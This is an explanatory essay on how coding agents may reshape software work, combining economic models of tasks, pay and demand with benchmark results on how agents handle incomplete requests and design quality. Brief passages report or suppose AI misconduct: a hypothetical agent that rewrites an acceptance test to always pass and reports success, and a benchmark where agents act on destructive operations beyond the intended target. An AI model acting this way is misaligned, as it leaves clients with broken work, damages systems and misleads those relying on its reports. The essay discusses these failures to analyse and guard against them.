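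That calculation keeps γ the same with and without the tool. If the agent also suggests improvements and raises γ to 0.9 for both workers, each produces 18. Both are better off, but the second worker no longer gains anything extra from being more talented. The authors recognise that generative AI provides some judgement of both kinds. The second kind is payoff judgement, which means knowing what to do in a given situation. It complements a tool only if the tool doesn't make people cut their own effort too far.

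Agrawal and colleagues' 2018 paper shows how help with choosing can change which judgement is valuable. Without good predictions, a cautious decision-maker takes a risky action only if they spot a hidden opportunity. With good predictions, they take the risky action more often anyway, so the useful skill is spotting a hidden cost that should stop them. The paper finds that better prediction is a substitute for judgement about hidden opportunities and a complement to judgement about hidden costs. The two papers are consistent because they consider different kinds of help. An agent that only builds features makes good ideas more valuable, while one that also works out which features patients would use may make it more valuable to notice why a feature is a bad idea.

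### When the tasks multiply together

The O-ring model gives another reason to expect the remaining human work to gain value. The economist Michael Kremer used it in 1993 to describe production in which one badly done step ruins the whole product, just as the failure of a rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks.

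Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the set-up. A job has *n* tasks, and output is the product of their qualities. The worker has *h* hours, and each hour spent on a task adds *a* to its quality. Spreading the time evenly gives an output of

(*ah*/*n*)ⁿ.

If machines take over *k* tasks and do each with quality θ, the worker can spend all *h* hours on the rest. Output becomes

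θᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a ten-hour job has five equal tasks, four of execution and one of judgement, and two hours of work gives each a quality of 1. Output is the product of the five qualities, so it is also 1. If an agent does the four execution tasks equally well, the worker can spend all ten hours on judgement, which raises both its quality and output to 5. If the agent's quality is only 0.8 on each task, output still roughly doubles, because 0.8⁴ × 5 is about 2.05. Automation reduces output only if the agent's quality falls below about 0.67. Gans and Goldfarb call this gain from concentrating on fewer tasks the focus mechanism.

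Parts of software work multiply in this way. A well-designed cancellation page is no use if the refund rule behind it is wrong. But the formula assumes that five times as much time produces five times the quality, and most decisions improve far less than that. A manager who spends ten hours deciding who gets a free slot won't find a policy five times better than they would have found in two. After a while, the saved time is worth more on another project, and the number of projects people want then matters most.

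The O-ring model also implies a risk for whoever does a job's last human task. Imas compares two firms that could each automate one task for $10 million. In one firm, the worker would still have 19 other tasks, so the firm would still need to pay someone. In the other, it is the job's only remaining human task, so automating it saves the whole salary. Coding agents therefore increase the reward for automating judgement by taking over execution. A reader commenting on Imas's essay concludes that such workers would become more and more valuable, then suddenly stop being valuable.

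### Decisions in the middle of an agent's work

AI may take over some decisions before it is better than people at making them. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model production as a sequence of steps, where AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. They show that a firm can minimise its costs by giving AI a step that people do better, if that step is inside such a chain.

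Suppose a developer would choose a slightly better place for the cancellation code than an agent would. To let the developer choose, the firm has to stop the agent, wait for the developer to read what it has done, and restart it. If this costs more than the better choice is worth, the firm will let the agent decide. Many matters of taste come up while the agent is working, including whether to copy the booking module or extend it. The decision to build online cancellation at all comes at the start, so a person can make it without interrupting the agent.

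Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring steps. This agrees with their theory, but neighbouring steps also tend to be similar, so AI may be good at all of them.

Limited attention has a similar effect. Agrawal and colleagues (2018) show that someone with many decisions to oversee will leave some to the machine, even where their own judgement would improve the result, to concentrate on those with more at stake. So when developers approve an agent's designs without reading them, it doesn't follow that the agent has better taste.

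### Removing the expert or the inexpert part

The models so far mostly concern how much a worker can produce. In *Expertise*, David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), both at MIT, instead ask who can still do a job once machines do part of it. They assume that people can do any task at or below their level of expertise and none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who qualifies.

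If automation removes the easier tasks, the job becomes more demanding on average, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. If it removes the hardest tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. The main example compares two kinds of American clerical work that computers changed between 1980 and 2018.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What automation mostly removed | Less expert tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | More expert tasks, such as flagging prices that are out of line |
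| What remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing |
| Employment | Fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million | Rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay, after inflation | Rose from $13.07 to $18.17 | Fell from $14.30 to $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise a task requires by how rare and specialised the words in its description are, so they didn't have to decide occupation by occupation which tasks were difficult. The comparison is observational, so the growth of large warehouses, for instance, could have created jobs for inventory clerks regardless of how their tasks changed. They also accept that accounting clerks may have become so productive that customers didn't need as many, although they rule this out in their model by assuming a price elasticity above one.

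For programmers, the prediction depends on whether agents take over the expert part of the job or the routine part. Writing correct code used to take years to learn, and a practice manager couldn't do it. If agents write the code and the remaining work is deciding how much notice patients must give, the manager can do that work, and the programmer's training no longer keeps competitors out. The opposite may happen at a bank replacing its payments system. Agents take over the routine code there, leaving people to choose a design that can survive a failure halfway through a transfer, which few can do. The same technology could make one part of the occupation easier to enter and another part harder. Agents could also learn to design payments systems, and then that work would no longer require an expert either.

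Autor's MIT (2026) lecture slides make the wage prediction slightly less gloomy. Automation raises productivity whichever tasks it removes, so when it removes expert tasks, pay may stay level instead of falling.

### How tightly a job holds together

Autor and Thompson assume that the remaining tasks stay in the same job. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) examine when that is true. They point out that the labour market prices whole jobs rather than individual tasks. If an employer can easily separate the tasks, the job is a weak bundle, and AI can take one task while a person does the rest. The job gets narrower, and workers lose out if customers don't buy much more as prices fall. In a strong bundle, the employer can't separate the tasks, so AI improves the worker's performance without replacing the worker.

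A Princeton summary of a talk by Garicano lists three things that can keep tasks bundled in one job: a need to synchronise actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that an employer can only measure together. Radiologists have kept their jobs, and hospitals are hiring more of them than ever, partly because they also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. Garicano expects the price of clean, easily verified tasks to collapse quickly unless something else protects the job.

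Naur in effect claimed that programming is a strong bundle. If that is still true, a firm can't hand all the coding to agents and keep good designers for long. But if an agent can explain a program well enough for a designer to work on it without having written any of it, the bundle becomes weaker. Small isolated jobs, such as adding a cancel button with a clear acceptance test, were probably never strongly bundled.

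In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, a senior developer might keep both the design work and the responsibility for the code, but no longer need a junior to write it. That would fit the finding in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) that hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40% while hiring of experienced ones was unaffected.

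### A worked example of demand

The total hours people work depend on how much more software customers buy as it gets cheaper. The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. These percentages compound over large price cuts, so with elasticity ε, cutting the price from 10 to *p* multiplies the quantity bought by (10/*p*)^ε.

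A hypothetical project needs 10 human hours, 8 for execution and 2 for judgement. AI cuts execution to 1 hour but adds computing costs equal to the cost of half an hour of human work. This example assumes that an hour of work costs the same as before, that competition passes all savings on to customers, and that the price elasticity of demand is 1.5.

1. The cost of a project falls from 10 to 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5.
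2. Customers buy (10/3.5)^1.5 ≈ 4.83 times as many projects.
3. Each project takes 3 human hours, so total human hours go from 10 to 3 × 4.83 ≈ 14.5.

Human work per project has fallen by 70%, but total human work has risen by 45%. Now suppose AI then takes over judgement too, and the computing cost per project stays the same. The table repeats the calculation for smaller amounts of human time and other elasticities.

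| Human hours per project | Cost per project | Total human hours, elasticity 0.5 | Total human hours, elasticity 1 | Total human hours, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (before AI) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 17.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 13.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

With an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same amount as before, but some of the money now goes on computing, so human hours fall. With an elasticity of 0.5, they spend less, and human hours fall by about half at the first step. Because of the computing costs, employment grows in this example only if elasticity is above about 1.15, rather than the threshold of 1 that people often cite.

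With an elasticity of 1.5, total hours rise at first, peak at about 17 when a project takes one human hour, and then fall. At the peak, people account for two-thirds of the cost of a project. In general, cutting human time further raises total hours only while people's share of the cost is greater than 1/ε. Beyond that point, saving an hour of human work barely lowers the price, because customers are paying mostly for computing. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, similarly finds that across the whole economy, automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the others, but automating all of them lowers it.

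Demand for developers could therefore grow for years while AI steadily took over their work, and then drop. Nobody could predict the fall to 2.5 just from seeing employment rise from 10 to 14.5 to 17.2. Rising employment is good evidence that customers want more software, but it does little to show that judgement is safe from automation.

The kind of work also changes, which the totals do not show. After the first step, each project still needs two hours of judgement, so demand for judgement rises with the number of projects at every elasticity in the table.

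| Elasticity | Hours of execution (8 before) | Hours of judgement (2 before) | Total (10 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 1.5 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, judgement is in greater demand than ever, but half the work has gone.

The late rows of the first table are the least reliable. They assume that computing costs stay constant while human time per project falls a hundredfold. If computing costs also fell by 90%, total human hours would be about 46 at 0.3 hours per project and 42 at 0.03. But the second figure would require customers to buy about 1,400 times as many projects as before AI, which is hard to believe. Demand probably becomes less elastic as people get the software they most wanted, in which case human hours would start to decline sooner.

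### What is known about the elasticity of software

There is no agreed figure for the elasticity of demand for software. The best evidence that it has been above one is historical. TPRI (2026), a technology policy research group at Boston University, argues that better tools made software cheaper and better, that demand was elastic enough to absorb the gains, and that the number of developers grew as a result. This is a reasonable reading of the past, but customers also bought more software because computers got cheaper, incomes rose and the internet spread, so we can't tell from the growth in developer jobs how much of the increase came from lower software prices.

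According to the Jevons paradox, people may use more of a resource in total when they can use it more efficiently. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies this idea to software, but treats it as an open empirical question whether demand will grow by more than the price falls. The forecast that the world's need for software has no upper limit doesn't settle the question, because people can want unlimited software and still spend less on it in total as it gets cheaper.

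The elasticity probably also differs between kinds of software. If the price fell by 80%, a company that needs one payroll system wouldn't buy five, but a clinic might order its first program.

An elasticity above one may not protect jobs if AI can fill the new positions too. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire either people or AI workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and firms' reluctance to hire people accounts for more of the lost jobs than layoffs do. The rise is only 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4, and 0.3 with 8. The worked example gives a much better result for employment at 1.5 because it reserves three hours of every project for people. The simulation reserves no work for them, so they keep their jobs only when firms grow fast enough to employ them as well as the AI. These elasticities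 are assumptions chosen to explore the model, so the simulation doesn't show which case applies to software.

### Demand, pay and who gets the work

Demand for judgement can rise nearly fivefold, as in the worked example, without raising the pay of the people who supply it. Their pay also depends on how many others can do the same work, as Autor and Thompson (2026) stress again in *Beyond Job Displacement*. If the judgement software needs is mostly domain expertise, the new entrants include every practice manager, accountant and nurse who can describe what their workplace needs.

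If few people can supply good judgement, their pay rises, which limits the growth in work. Suppose that in the worked example the price of an hour of judgement doubles. A project now costs 1 + 4 + 0.5 = 5.5 instead of 3.5. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy only 2.45 times as many projects as before AI, and total human hours come to about 7.4 instead of 14.5. Employment therefore falls instead of rising, though people with good judgement earn twice as much per hour. Higher pay also gives firms more reason to automate judgement and clients more reason to accept an agent's second-best choice.

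Individual programmers may do much better or worse than the average. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) models workers who have different levels of skill at different tasks. When machines take over one task, the others make up more of the job, so a worker's pay depends on how good they are at those. Coding agents could therefore raise the pay of a mediocre coder who is good at finding out what clients need and lower the pay of a brilliant coder who avoids clients, even if the two earned the same before.

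The work may also go to people in other occupations. In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues suggested that if machines read radiology scans, the judgement about treatment might stay with the radiologist, move to another doctor, or go to someone in a new combined job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans expects job boundaries in software to move quickly as firms separate oversight, contact with clients, and technical execution. A software company might have a former nurse deal with clients, one experienced engineer oversee the work, and agents do the technical work.

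Some of the work may never reach a software company. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) considers customers who use agents to build replacements for software they used to buy. If a clinic's practice manager spends an afternoon getting an agent to add online cancellation, the clinic gains software and the manager has exercised judgement, but labour statistics will probably still count the afternoon as health administration.

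## Experiments on incomplete requests

How an agent handles details missing from a request partly determines whether a practice manager can get working software in an afternoon. Researchers test this by removing some information from a fully specified programming task and giving an agent the rest. In some versions, the agent can question a second language model that simulates the client and has the full requirements. Researchers then check the finished software with tests hidden from the agent.

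The most useful experiments compare three conditions: the incomplete request alone, the same request with a client who can answer questions, and the complete requirements. Suppose an agent passes 10% of tasks with the request alone, 40% when it can ask questions, and 50% with complete requirements. Asking questions then closes three-quarters of the gap caused by the missing information. The agent still fails half of the tasks with complete requirements, for other reasons such as bugs.

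These experiments rely on hidden tests, so they can only cover decisions that have a right answer, such as the clinic's notice period, which the manager knows but didn't mention. They can't test who should get the free slot, because the clinic hasn't decided. Simulated clients are also more patient than real ones, and most don't change their minds about what they want.

### A hundred freelance jobs

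*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the experiment closest to commercial work. It uses 100 tasks based on jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each client had paid at least $4,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements that mattered for delivery, about five per job, from the original requests and the conversations between clients and freelancers. Two reviewers with industry experience then checked the tasks.

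The agent starts with an incomplete request and a folder of files, and can ask any number of questions. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, and a supervisor agent running on the same model checks each reply before the agent sees it. Once the agent stops asking questions, the researchers start two separate runs from the same conversation. In one, the agent writes the software without further contact, and passes the job only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, with 512 questions across all the jobs. Keeping the runs separate lets the researchers distinguish misunderstanding from bad coding without the questions giving hints to the agent writing the software.

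| Model | Jobs passed | Score on requirement questions | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | $0.10 |

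Each pass rate has a margin of error of nine or ten points, so the order of models with similar rates means little. Astra met 88.5% of individual requirements, but missing one fails the whole job. If its misses were independent, it would pass about 54% of jobs with five requirements each. It passed 67%, so its misses probably cluster in the same jobs, as in the earlier arithmetic on dependent choices.

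Two models also did the same jobs with no client contact and with complete requirements.

| Model and measure | No client contact | After asking questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, jobs passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, individual requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, jobs passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, individual requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

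Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 52% for Flash. When given complete requirements, Luna did at least about as well as Astra did by asking questions, even though Astra is a much better model and cost more than fifty times as much to run.

### How far the freelance results go

These results are strong evidence that much of the information has to come from the client, but not that a developer must write it down. Luna's pass rate rose from 6% to 49% without a written specification. The agent chose the questions, and the client only had to answer them.

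A complete specification still added 26 points for Luna (95% confidence interval 14 to 37) compared with an interview conducted by one of the weaker models. A better interviewer might narrow that gap. Li and colleagues didn't run Astra with complete requirements, so its 33 failures could be due mostly to missing information or mostly to bugs. Scores on the requirement questions suggest, though, that Astra had learned or worked out most of the requirements. It scored 87.5% after asking, while Luna and Flash scored 93.1% and 96.2% with the complete requirements in front of them.

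The 6% figure probably understates what agents can do. Automatic tests require the program to start in a particular way and use particular input and output formats. An agent that picks a different but sensible format can fail even if a real client would have been happy with it. Without client contact, the agent may have no way to learn the agreed format. The 6% therefore reflects both what agents didn't know about the client's business and what they didn't know about how the tests work, and the published scores don't separate the two.

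The agents' instructions also told them to clarify anything critical, so the experiment can't show whether they would have asked unprompted. The researchers excluded design-oriented jobs because these are hard to mark objectively, which leaves out much of the work where taste matters. Astra, which ranked first, helped write the requirement questions, the acceptance tests and the model solutions. The researchers confirmed that the tests accept alternative correct programs and reject deliberately wrong ones, but Astra could still have had an advantage where a client's conversation had more than one reasonable interpretation.

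The agents tended to stop asking questions too early. Although they could ask any number of questions, by the end of a typical conversation the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The agents worked out many of the others from partial answers and the files. Even after a full explanation, they gave wrong answers to 3% to 6% of the questions about requirements. They also failed to build 6% to 8% of all requirements after describing them correctly.

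### Noticing a gap and stopping to ask

An agent that hasn't been told to ask questions must first notice that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 reports of real software faults, removing details such as error messages. Models rarely asked about the missing details unless instructed to. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports. The shortened reports were vaguer than most naturally incomplete ones, so the models had plenty of reason to ask.

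Two sets of experiments on small programming problems seem to give conflicting results on whether models can work out what to ask. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) took 750 problems and made three versions of each: one without the goal, one without a technical condition, and one with a vague term in place of a precise one. GPT5-Coder asked about 66% of the missing conditions in its first reply and had recovered 95% by the end of the conversation. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 problems and found much worse results. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.30 on the main measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards asking the key questions early.

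Both benchmarks tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. In ClarEval, its first reply covered 85% of the key points about what the user wanted. In ClarifyCodeBench, it scored 0.12 and asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem, though it needed about 1.6. A likely reason for the difference is that ClarEval graded the model's questions, while ClarifyCodeBench let it choose between asking a question and submitting code. The model could often identify what was missing when that was the task, but tended to submit code when it had the choice. The benchmarks also deleted different information, and a missing goal is easier to notice than a missing sentence about tied scores.

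ClarifyCodeBench probably overstates the problem. Two of the three failures that Fang and colleagues describe in detail look like ordinary mistakes that the model could have avoided without asking a question. In one, the shortened text still includes the stack's starting size of 100 cards, but the model starts with none. In the other, the text still includes the requirement to find the shortest palindrome, but the model returns a longer one. One of the benchmark's requests is ambiguous, though, because "the square of A + B" could mean (*A* + *B*)² or *A*² + *B*.

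Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks. They kept only tasks that models almost never passed by guessing instead of asking. Half the tasks involved changing software and half writing database queries. With full information, four leading models of early 2026 passed 67% to 85% of the software tasks within three attempts. When the information was hidden and the models had to decide whether to ask for it, they passed 1% to 9%.

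The experiment's design partly explains that collapse. The models asked about only 24% to 36% of the gaps in the software tasks, and they could not pass a task if any gap was left open. A typical task had four gaps, so an agent with a 35% chance of asking about each one would ask about all four less than 2% of the time. In real projects, a conventional answer is good enough for many choices. The low share of gaps the models asked about is therefore better evidence of a weakness than the pass rate.

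On the software tasks, between 44% and 74% of the agents' questions had nothing to do with information missing from the request. Trinh and colleagues found that GPT models tended to form a wrong belief and carry on confidently, while Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

### When to ask

An agent could question the client before starting, while coding or after showing a first version. HiL-Bench contains evidence against asking questions before looking at the code or data. When Claude Opus 4.6 could explore the database, its questions covered 61% of the gaps in the query tasks, compared with 11% when it had only the written request. Many gaps become visible only when the agent finds, for example, seven rating columns and no indication of which one to use.

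In SWE-Clar, when agents could mix questions with coding, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both models also understood the requirements less well at the end. SWE-Clar suggests that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. Together, the two results favour reading the files first, then asking questions, then writing code, at least when the client already knows what they want.

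Many clients discover what they want only when they see a version of the software, as Brooks argued. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation, using 75 tasks adapted from existing tests. A simulated developer starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's code and adds requirements one at a time. The researchers studied thousands of real messages and modelled this developer on the brief, demanding ones they found.

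| Model | Everything stated at the start | Requirements added in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The stronger models succeeded about half as often, and the cost per task for GPT 5.5 rose from $2.78 to $9.84. Misunderstanding accounted for a fairly small share of the failures. Of the causes that Raghavendra and colleagues identified, about a third were technical bugs, about a third were forgotten requirements, and about 14% were bad assumptions. Another 12% were requirements that the simulated developer had never mentioned, which is a fault in the test.

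This is good evidence that, with models from mid-2026, stating every wish at the start produced better software than revealing the same wishes gradually. It supports writing a precise specification when clients already know what they want. For everyone else, the practical remedy may be to use a rough version to work out the requirements and then have an agent start again from a clean list, though none of these experiments tried that.

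*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 109 tasks from recorded sessions between real users and coding agents. A simulated user was given the original user's wishes and stepped in when the agent being tested went wrong. Across seven models, those that passed more tasks needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of tasks and needed 1.38 corrections per task, counting each hint as a fifth of a correction. MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% and needed 2.17. People who compared the simulated users with real ones couldn't reliably tell them apart. However, *SWE-Together* kept fewer than 1% of the initial sessions and favoured those with clear goals, so it probably leaves out the hardest cases of vague intent.

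The best agent also depends on the person using it. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with different agents and found that the top-ranked model changed with how users specified and developed their requirements. When they replayed 16 people's own sessions, 14 of those people changed their rankings of the agents. A single score for how well an agent understands intent can therefore mislead someone who gives unusually brief or detailed instructions.

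### Training models to ask

Models can apparently be trained to ask better questions. In one of Trinh and colleagues' experiments, a fairly small model gained 0.3 points each time it asked about a real gap in the request and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of each task, it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and passed more new tasks. Training on database queries alone also improved its questions about software, which suggests that it had learned something more general than what to ask about databases.

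Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied what makes a question worth asking. They removed different kinds of information from fault reports and estimated how much each mattered to a coding agent. Error messages seemed to matter most, though the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking. They also compared questions that users could and couldn't answer. For example, a user can paste an error message but probably can't describe the program's internal state.

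They then trained CLARITI, a small model that only asks questions and leaves the coding to another agent. Its reward had four equal parts:

- The request doesn't already contain the answer.
- The question is specific to this problem and doesn't repeat another one.
- The user can be expected to know the answer.
- The answer is the kind of information that helps an agent succeed.

The training procedure applied these checks in order and gave no reward to a set of questions that failed any of them. Otherwise, the model could have scored well on answerability by asking about facts already in the request. The researchers compared the trained model with other ways of filling in missing information, using 250 incomplete fault reports.

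| Source of questions | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| CLARITI trained without the answerability reward | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| CLARITI trained without the usefulness reward | 2.2 | 32.0% |
| None needed, because the agent has the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI closed 75% of the gap and matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its lead of 1.2 points amounts to three tasks. Without the answerability reward, asking questions barely helped. Even with the full version, the user could answer only 37% of the questions.

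Developers of coding agents could use the same method on much larger models, so people who make a living by asking clients good questions can't assume that agents will stay bad at it. But the training needs a record of the right answers, which fault reports and finished projects supply. Right answers are harder to get for a decision the client has never made.

### Answers that are already in the project

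Sometimes asking the client is the wrong approach, because the client doesn't know there is a problem. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation got lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

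The researchers built 64 tasks like this one. Each has five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's code, its records or its behaviour when run. The opening instruction covers at most two of them and may reflect a mistaken belief. The researchers compared three conditions: following the instruction literally, treating it as evidence about what the project needs, and having a complete specification.

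GPT-5.6 Sol met 32% of requirements when it followed instructions literally, 49% when it treated them as evidence, and 89% with the complete specification. This change in the prompt, from literal instructions to evidence, improved the results of all eight leading models tested by 16 to 34 points. Even then, the share of tasks on which they met all five requirements was 53 to 67 points lower than with the complete specification. The tests didn't include Claude or GPT-6 models.

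Most of the failures came from poor use of evidence. In 21 of the 100 failed attempts that the researchers examined, the agent never fixed a problem that its own check had displayed. In another 25, it replaced a rule documented in the project with its own. A better model could avoid these failures of skill.

Liu and colleagues also examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project. That figure may be too high, because such inferences are easier to see afterwards than at the time. The other 48% could not be inferred from the project and would have had to come from somewhere else, usually the user.

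### Guesses that do damage

Deleting the wrong database may be impossible to undo, unlike a wrong guess about a cancel button, which is easy to fix. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on operations work, such as removing old files, changing permissions and restarting services. Each of the 69 tasks had 32 versions of its instruction, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do.

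The agents affected something outside the intended target or scope in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they took action. The vagueness of the target mattered most. When the instruction named a unique target, 68% of actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 9% when it used a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several candidates. The agents acted almost as often when the potential damage was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%).

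These were small or older models working without human approval of each command, so the rates don't predict what current agents would do with normal safeguards. The comparison between harnesses probably matters more. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 11% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from whether the harness gives the agent an obvious way to ask, which a company can change without waiting for a better model.

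These results are consistent with the advice to treat instructions as evidence. In the payment example, the records point to a single answer, so an agent should infer it. An agent that picks a likely database from the context is also looking beyond the wording, but "the old one" fits several databases equally well, so it should ask. It should also need stronger evidence when it can't undo the action. Experienced engineers do this routinely. The agents in this experiment mostly didn't, more because they misjudged the risk than because they misunderstood the language.

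### Understanding a request and carrying it out

An agent can also understand a request and choose not to fulfil it properly. Suppose the clinic's agent knows what the manager wants but can't get the 24-hour rule to work, so it changes the acceptance test to always pass. The manager then gets a broken rule and a report that the test passed.

A more detailed request can help an agent that misunderstood, but it does little about one that cheats. For cheating, the manager would need a check that the agent can't alter, or a different agent. SWE-Clar keeps its acceptance tests out of the coding agent's reach so that the agent can't alter them.

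### Newer models on the same tests

Comparing scores from different tests is a poor way to measure progress because the tests differ so much in difficulty. A few tests include both older and newer models from the same company.

| Test | Models compared | Measure | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Clar | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Score on requirement questions | 78.1% | 87.5% |
| SWE-Clar | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Jobs passed | 57% | 67% |
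| SWE-Together | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | Corrections per task | 1.59 | 1.38 |
| Ambig-SWE | Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4 | Accuracy in telling complete from incomplete requests | 84% | 89% |
| HiL-Bench, software tasks | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | Share of gaps asked about | 23.5% | 27.0% |
| ClarifyCodeBench | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Score for asking key questions early | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Most of the changes are improvements, but many are small. The clearest is Astra's nine-point gain in understanding clients' requirements, where the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap. Astra helped write the questions, however, which may have raised its score. Models seem to be improving more slowly at deciding to ask questions without being told to. GPT-5 was much better at programming than GPT-4o but no better at asking, and extra reasoning time didn't make Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask more.

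One plausible explanation is that developers have had more reason to train models to finish tasks than to stop and ask questions. Most coding tests state the requirements in full and give no credit for a good question. If that is the cause, models could quickly get better at asking once developers reward it, as they did in the training experiments. The table has too few pairs to estimate a rate of progress.

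## Experiments on design quality and taste

Hidden tests can show whether an agent built what the client wanted, but not which of the clinic's two cancellation features is better designed, because the short function and the copied booking module both pass. To compare the designs, somebody has to inspect the code, ask an experienced developer, or wait until the clinic wants a change. Researchers have tried all three methods on AI-written programs. Most report design problems that the tests missed, though some have little to do with taste.

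### Ways to measure a design

Programmers usually divide a large program into parts. In Java and similar languages, the parts are classes, each combining data with the functions that use it. *Coupling* is the extent to which classes depend on one another, and *cohesion* is how closely the contents of one class belong together. When coupling is low and cohesion is high, a programmer can usually make a change in one place. A *code smell* is a pattern that often signals a design problem, such as a very long function. Tools can measure all three automatically, but the measurements omit much of what makes a design good.

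| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling | How many other classes each class depends on | Two copies of the same rule that must change together |
| Cohesion | Whether the functions in a class use the same data | Tidy classes that match nothing in the client's business |
| Code smells | Patterns that often cause trouble later | A clean design for the wrong problem |
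| Ease of later change | The time, cost or errors when someone extends the program | Changes that the researchers didn't think of |
| Expert review | Whether an experienced developer would accept the code | The reviewer's own habits, and disagreement between reviewers |

Ease of later change comes closest to what design quality means, but it depends on which changes the client asks for. Suppose putting the clinic's cancellation rules in a separate module takes two extra hours and saves five if the clinic later wants different rules for each doctor. The separate module saves time on average only if the chance of that request is above 40%. Someone who knows the clinic can estimate that chance much better than someone who has only read the code. Part of what developers call taste is therefore a prediction of what the client will ask for.

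### The Auckland board game

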